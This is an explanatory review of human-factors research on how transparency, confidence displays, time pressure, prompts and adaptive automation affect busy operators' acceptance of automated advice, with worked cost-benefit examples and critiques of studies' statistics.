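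Showing an aid's confidence doesn't always help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with advice that was right 75% of the time. Some of them also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They used this information, but it didn't make them more accurate overall. Confidence information may matter less when people examine every recommendation anyway.

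A more reliable alarm can also reduce the burden of checking. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* compared people who had no alarm with people whose alarms missed some faults and were about 69% to 94% reliable. Even the least reliable alarm improved monitoring. But people using it had to put more effort into attention and did relatively worse on a concurrent task, which a designer would have missed by measuring only monitoring.

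### Do explanations help when time is short?

Many researchers have tried to make advice easier to judge by showing how the aid arrived at it, which they call transparency. In the vehicle task, the less transparent display showed how much weight the aid gave to capabilities such as fuel consumption. The more transparent one also showed how the aid made its calculations. People with the extra information had more to read, but they were more accurate, decided faster and rated their workload lower, perhaps because they had less to work out for themselves.

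In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice in a similar task. The shorter deadline made them less accurate and raised their workload ratings. Transparency improved accuracy but didn't offset the harm from the shorter deadline.

Explanations can still help people in a hurry. Suppose a better display raised accuracy from 80% to 85% when people had 25 seconds, and from 70% to 75% when they had 12. It would help equally at both deadlines, but hurrying would still reduce accuracy by 10 points. A designer should want the better display, though it wouldn't fully make up for the lost time.

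An aid's explanations may help less when the operator has a second task, because people may notice that an explanation is there without having time to read it. In a 2023 experiment, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft found that greater transparency made people with a second task more inclined to agree with the aid. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes this kind of bias as an exception. Transparency has usually helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but some studies found no benefit, and in others people used the aid less accurately because they agreed with it too readily.

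In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that recommendations made people's decisions faster and more accurate. They had expected extra information to be most useful when people had no recommendation. People did seem to examine the information more closely then, but it improved their decisions only when they also had a recommendation. Withholding recommendations would keep people from accepting them blindly, but it would also make decisions slower and less accurate, which matters especially when people are busy.

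Another option is to let people ask for more detail. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants chose the fuller display for 41% of missions, and were more likely to choose it when a mission seemed difficult. But choosing a display is one more decision for a busy person. In the same research, giving everyone the fuller display made decisions faster but no more accurate, which would still help someone with other work to do.

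People can also learn how an aid works before they get busy. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told some participants in a ship-collision task beforehand which information the aid used. Those participants followed its advice more and performed better. An explanation given in advance takes no time from the work, although people have to remember it.

### Who should decide to switch the aid on?

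Even when an aid takes only one click to engage, the operator has to notice that they need it. A prompt can alert them, but it tends to appear when they have the least time to consider whether it is right. Ranes and colleagues found that Army pilots followed prompts more often when they rated their workload higher, though the timing of the prompts may partly explain this.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 prompts are worth following. Pilots with time to think follow 90% of the good prompts and 30% of the bad ones, so they engage the aid 72 times when it helps and 6 times when it does harm. Overloaded pilots follow every prompt, so they engage it 80 times when it helps and 20 times when it does harm. If a harmful engagement loses as much as a helpful one gains, the overloaded pilots have a net benefit of 60, compared with 66 for the pilots with time to think. They are still much better off than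 if they had ignored the prompts.

The designer could also remove the operator's decision by having the aid engage by itself. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared these approaches by having 24 Army aviators do four simulated flying tasks at once. Software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress and chose which task to automate when the estimate passed a threshold. In some sessions it only suggested the change, by turning a switch red, and in others it made the change itself. The researchers also varied whether a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds.

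The pilots trusted the automation more when it suggested changes they could refuse than when it forced changes on them. Their average workload ratings were similar, at 60.8 out of 100 with suggestions and 61.6 with forced changes, even though suggestions gave them extra decisions to make. With suggestions, they also scored about 84% on questions about what was going on, compared with 64% with forced changes. But one of these questions was which tasks had been automated, and people remember a switch they pressed themselves, which may explain part of the difference.

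Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the information panel, which shows pilots what the automation is doing, increased workload, and they recommend leaving it out by default. Their published averages don't support this well. Workload ratings were 61.0 with the panel and 61.4 without it, and multitasking efficiency scores were higher with the panel (0.80 compared with 0.63). The case for letting pilots refuse automation is stronger than the case for leaving out the panel.

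Telling people to be more careful doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, whenever some participants' trust in the aid was inappropriate, they got a message to take their time and check the display. The message made them no more accurate. A busy person may know they should check but have no time to.

It may be better to make the decision when the operator is less busy. Pilots could agree before a flight that an aid will take over tracking if radio traffic reaches a certain level, while keeping the right to refuse. Prompts could also come earlier. The software in Vogl and colleagues' experiment projected workload 5 seconds ahead, which is enough warning for a one-click switch but too little for an autopilot that takes 8 seconds to set up.

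### Predicting how people will cope with a design

Kirlik's model predicts when an aid is worth engaging, but not whether a busy person will notice that it has failed. Three software tools developed with NASA funding are meant to predict that kind of problem, and all three include a model of how people notice visual changes. That model predicts slower detection when the person is busy or when the signal is faint, unexpected or far from where they are looking.

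The Automation Design Advisor Tool evaluates flight management systems, the cockpit computers that help pilots plan and follow a route. The designer recreates the layout of the displays and controls and describes how pilots interact with them. The tool then gives red, amber or green ratings for six aspects of the design, including how easily pilots will notice changes and how complicated the modes are. In a test, five experts used the tool to rate three systems, and the ratings put the systems in the expected order. This is a weak test, since three systems can be ranked in only six ways and nobody compared the ratings with pilots' performance.

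A second tool, MIDAS-FAST, simulates an astronaut operating a robotic arm. It predicts that as automation takes over more of the movement, people will look less at the displays that would reveal a fault. In an experiment with 36 trained participants, more automation improved routine work and reduced workload, but made faults harder to detect and manage. The tool's predictions correlated at .97 with the results across three levels of automation. If that figure comes from three averages, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in six.

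The third tool, S-PRINT, most closely addresses the problem of a busy operator. Its user enters how much of the work the automation does, whether operators expect it to fail, how noticeable a failure is, and whether the aid fails by giving wrong advice or none. The tool then simulates an operator moving the robotic arm while monitoring a spacecraft cabin's air supply. Its developers compared its predictions with people's performance at two levels of workload, both when a fault-diagnosis aid worked and when it unexpectedly gave no advice.

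The predictions correlated at .99 with the time people took to detect faults and .88 with the time they took to repair them. With only four conditions, the first result is unlikely to be chance (p = .01), but the second could be (p = .12). A correlation can also be this high when every prediction is half the true time, so these results don't show that the predicted times were right. The tools look more useful for comparing designs than for deciding whether an operator will respond to a failure within, say, 20 seconds.

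### Easier to accept, right or wrong

The robotic arm results follow a wider pattern. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 16 experiments in 2014 and found that giving more of the work to automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. Something similar can happen with advice. Daly's weapons directors could accept all the current recommendations from a menu, which saved time but made it just as easy to accept wrong ones.

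Whether such a shortcut is worth having depends on the aid and on how busy the person is. Suppose it saves $s$ seconds per case but raises the share of wrong answers that people accept from $a$ to $b$. With the same symbols as in the checking rule, where $p$ is the value of a second, $r$ the aid's reliability and $L$ the loss from an accepted error, the shortcut pays if

$$p\,s > (1-r)(b-a)\,L$$

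A shortcut for accepting an aid's advice might save 4 seconds per decision but raise the share of advice accepted unchecked from 40% to 70%. If accepting wrong advice loses 100 units, the shortcut is worth using with a 90% reliable aid only when a second of the operator's time is worth more than 0.75 units. With a 60% reliable aid, the threshold is 3 units. The same shortcut could therefore help during a busy hour, when time is worth more, and do harm during a quiet one. A designer could offer it only when the workload is high, but operators used to the shortcut may check less at other times too.

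Making a check quicker doesn't force the same trade-off. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, for example, colour-changing routes made the AI's mistakes easier to reject. Some transparent displays also seem to help people tell good advice from bad. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes research in which people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones.

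A display that merely looks convincing can increase trust, speed up decisions and make people agree with the aid more often. To find out whether a new design helps busy people judge an aid, a designer has to test it on people who have other work to do, include some wrong advice, and count how often they reject that advice.
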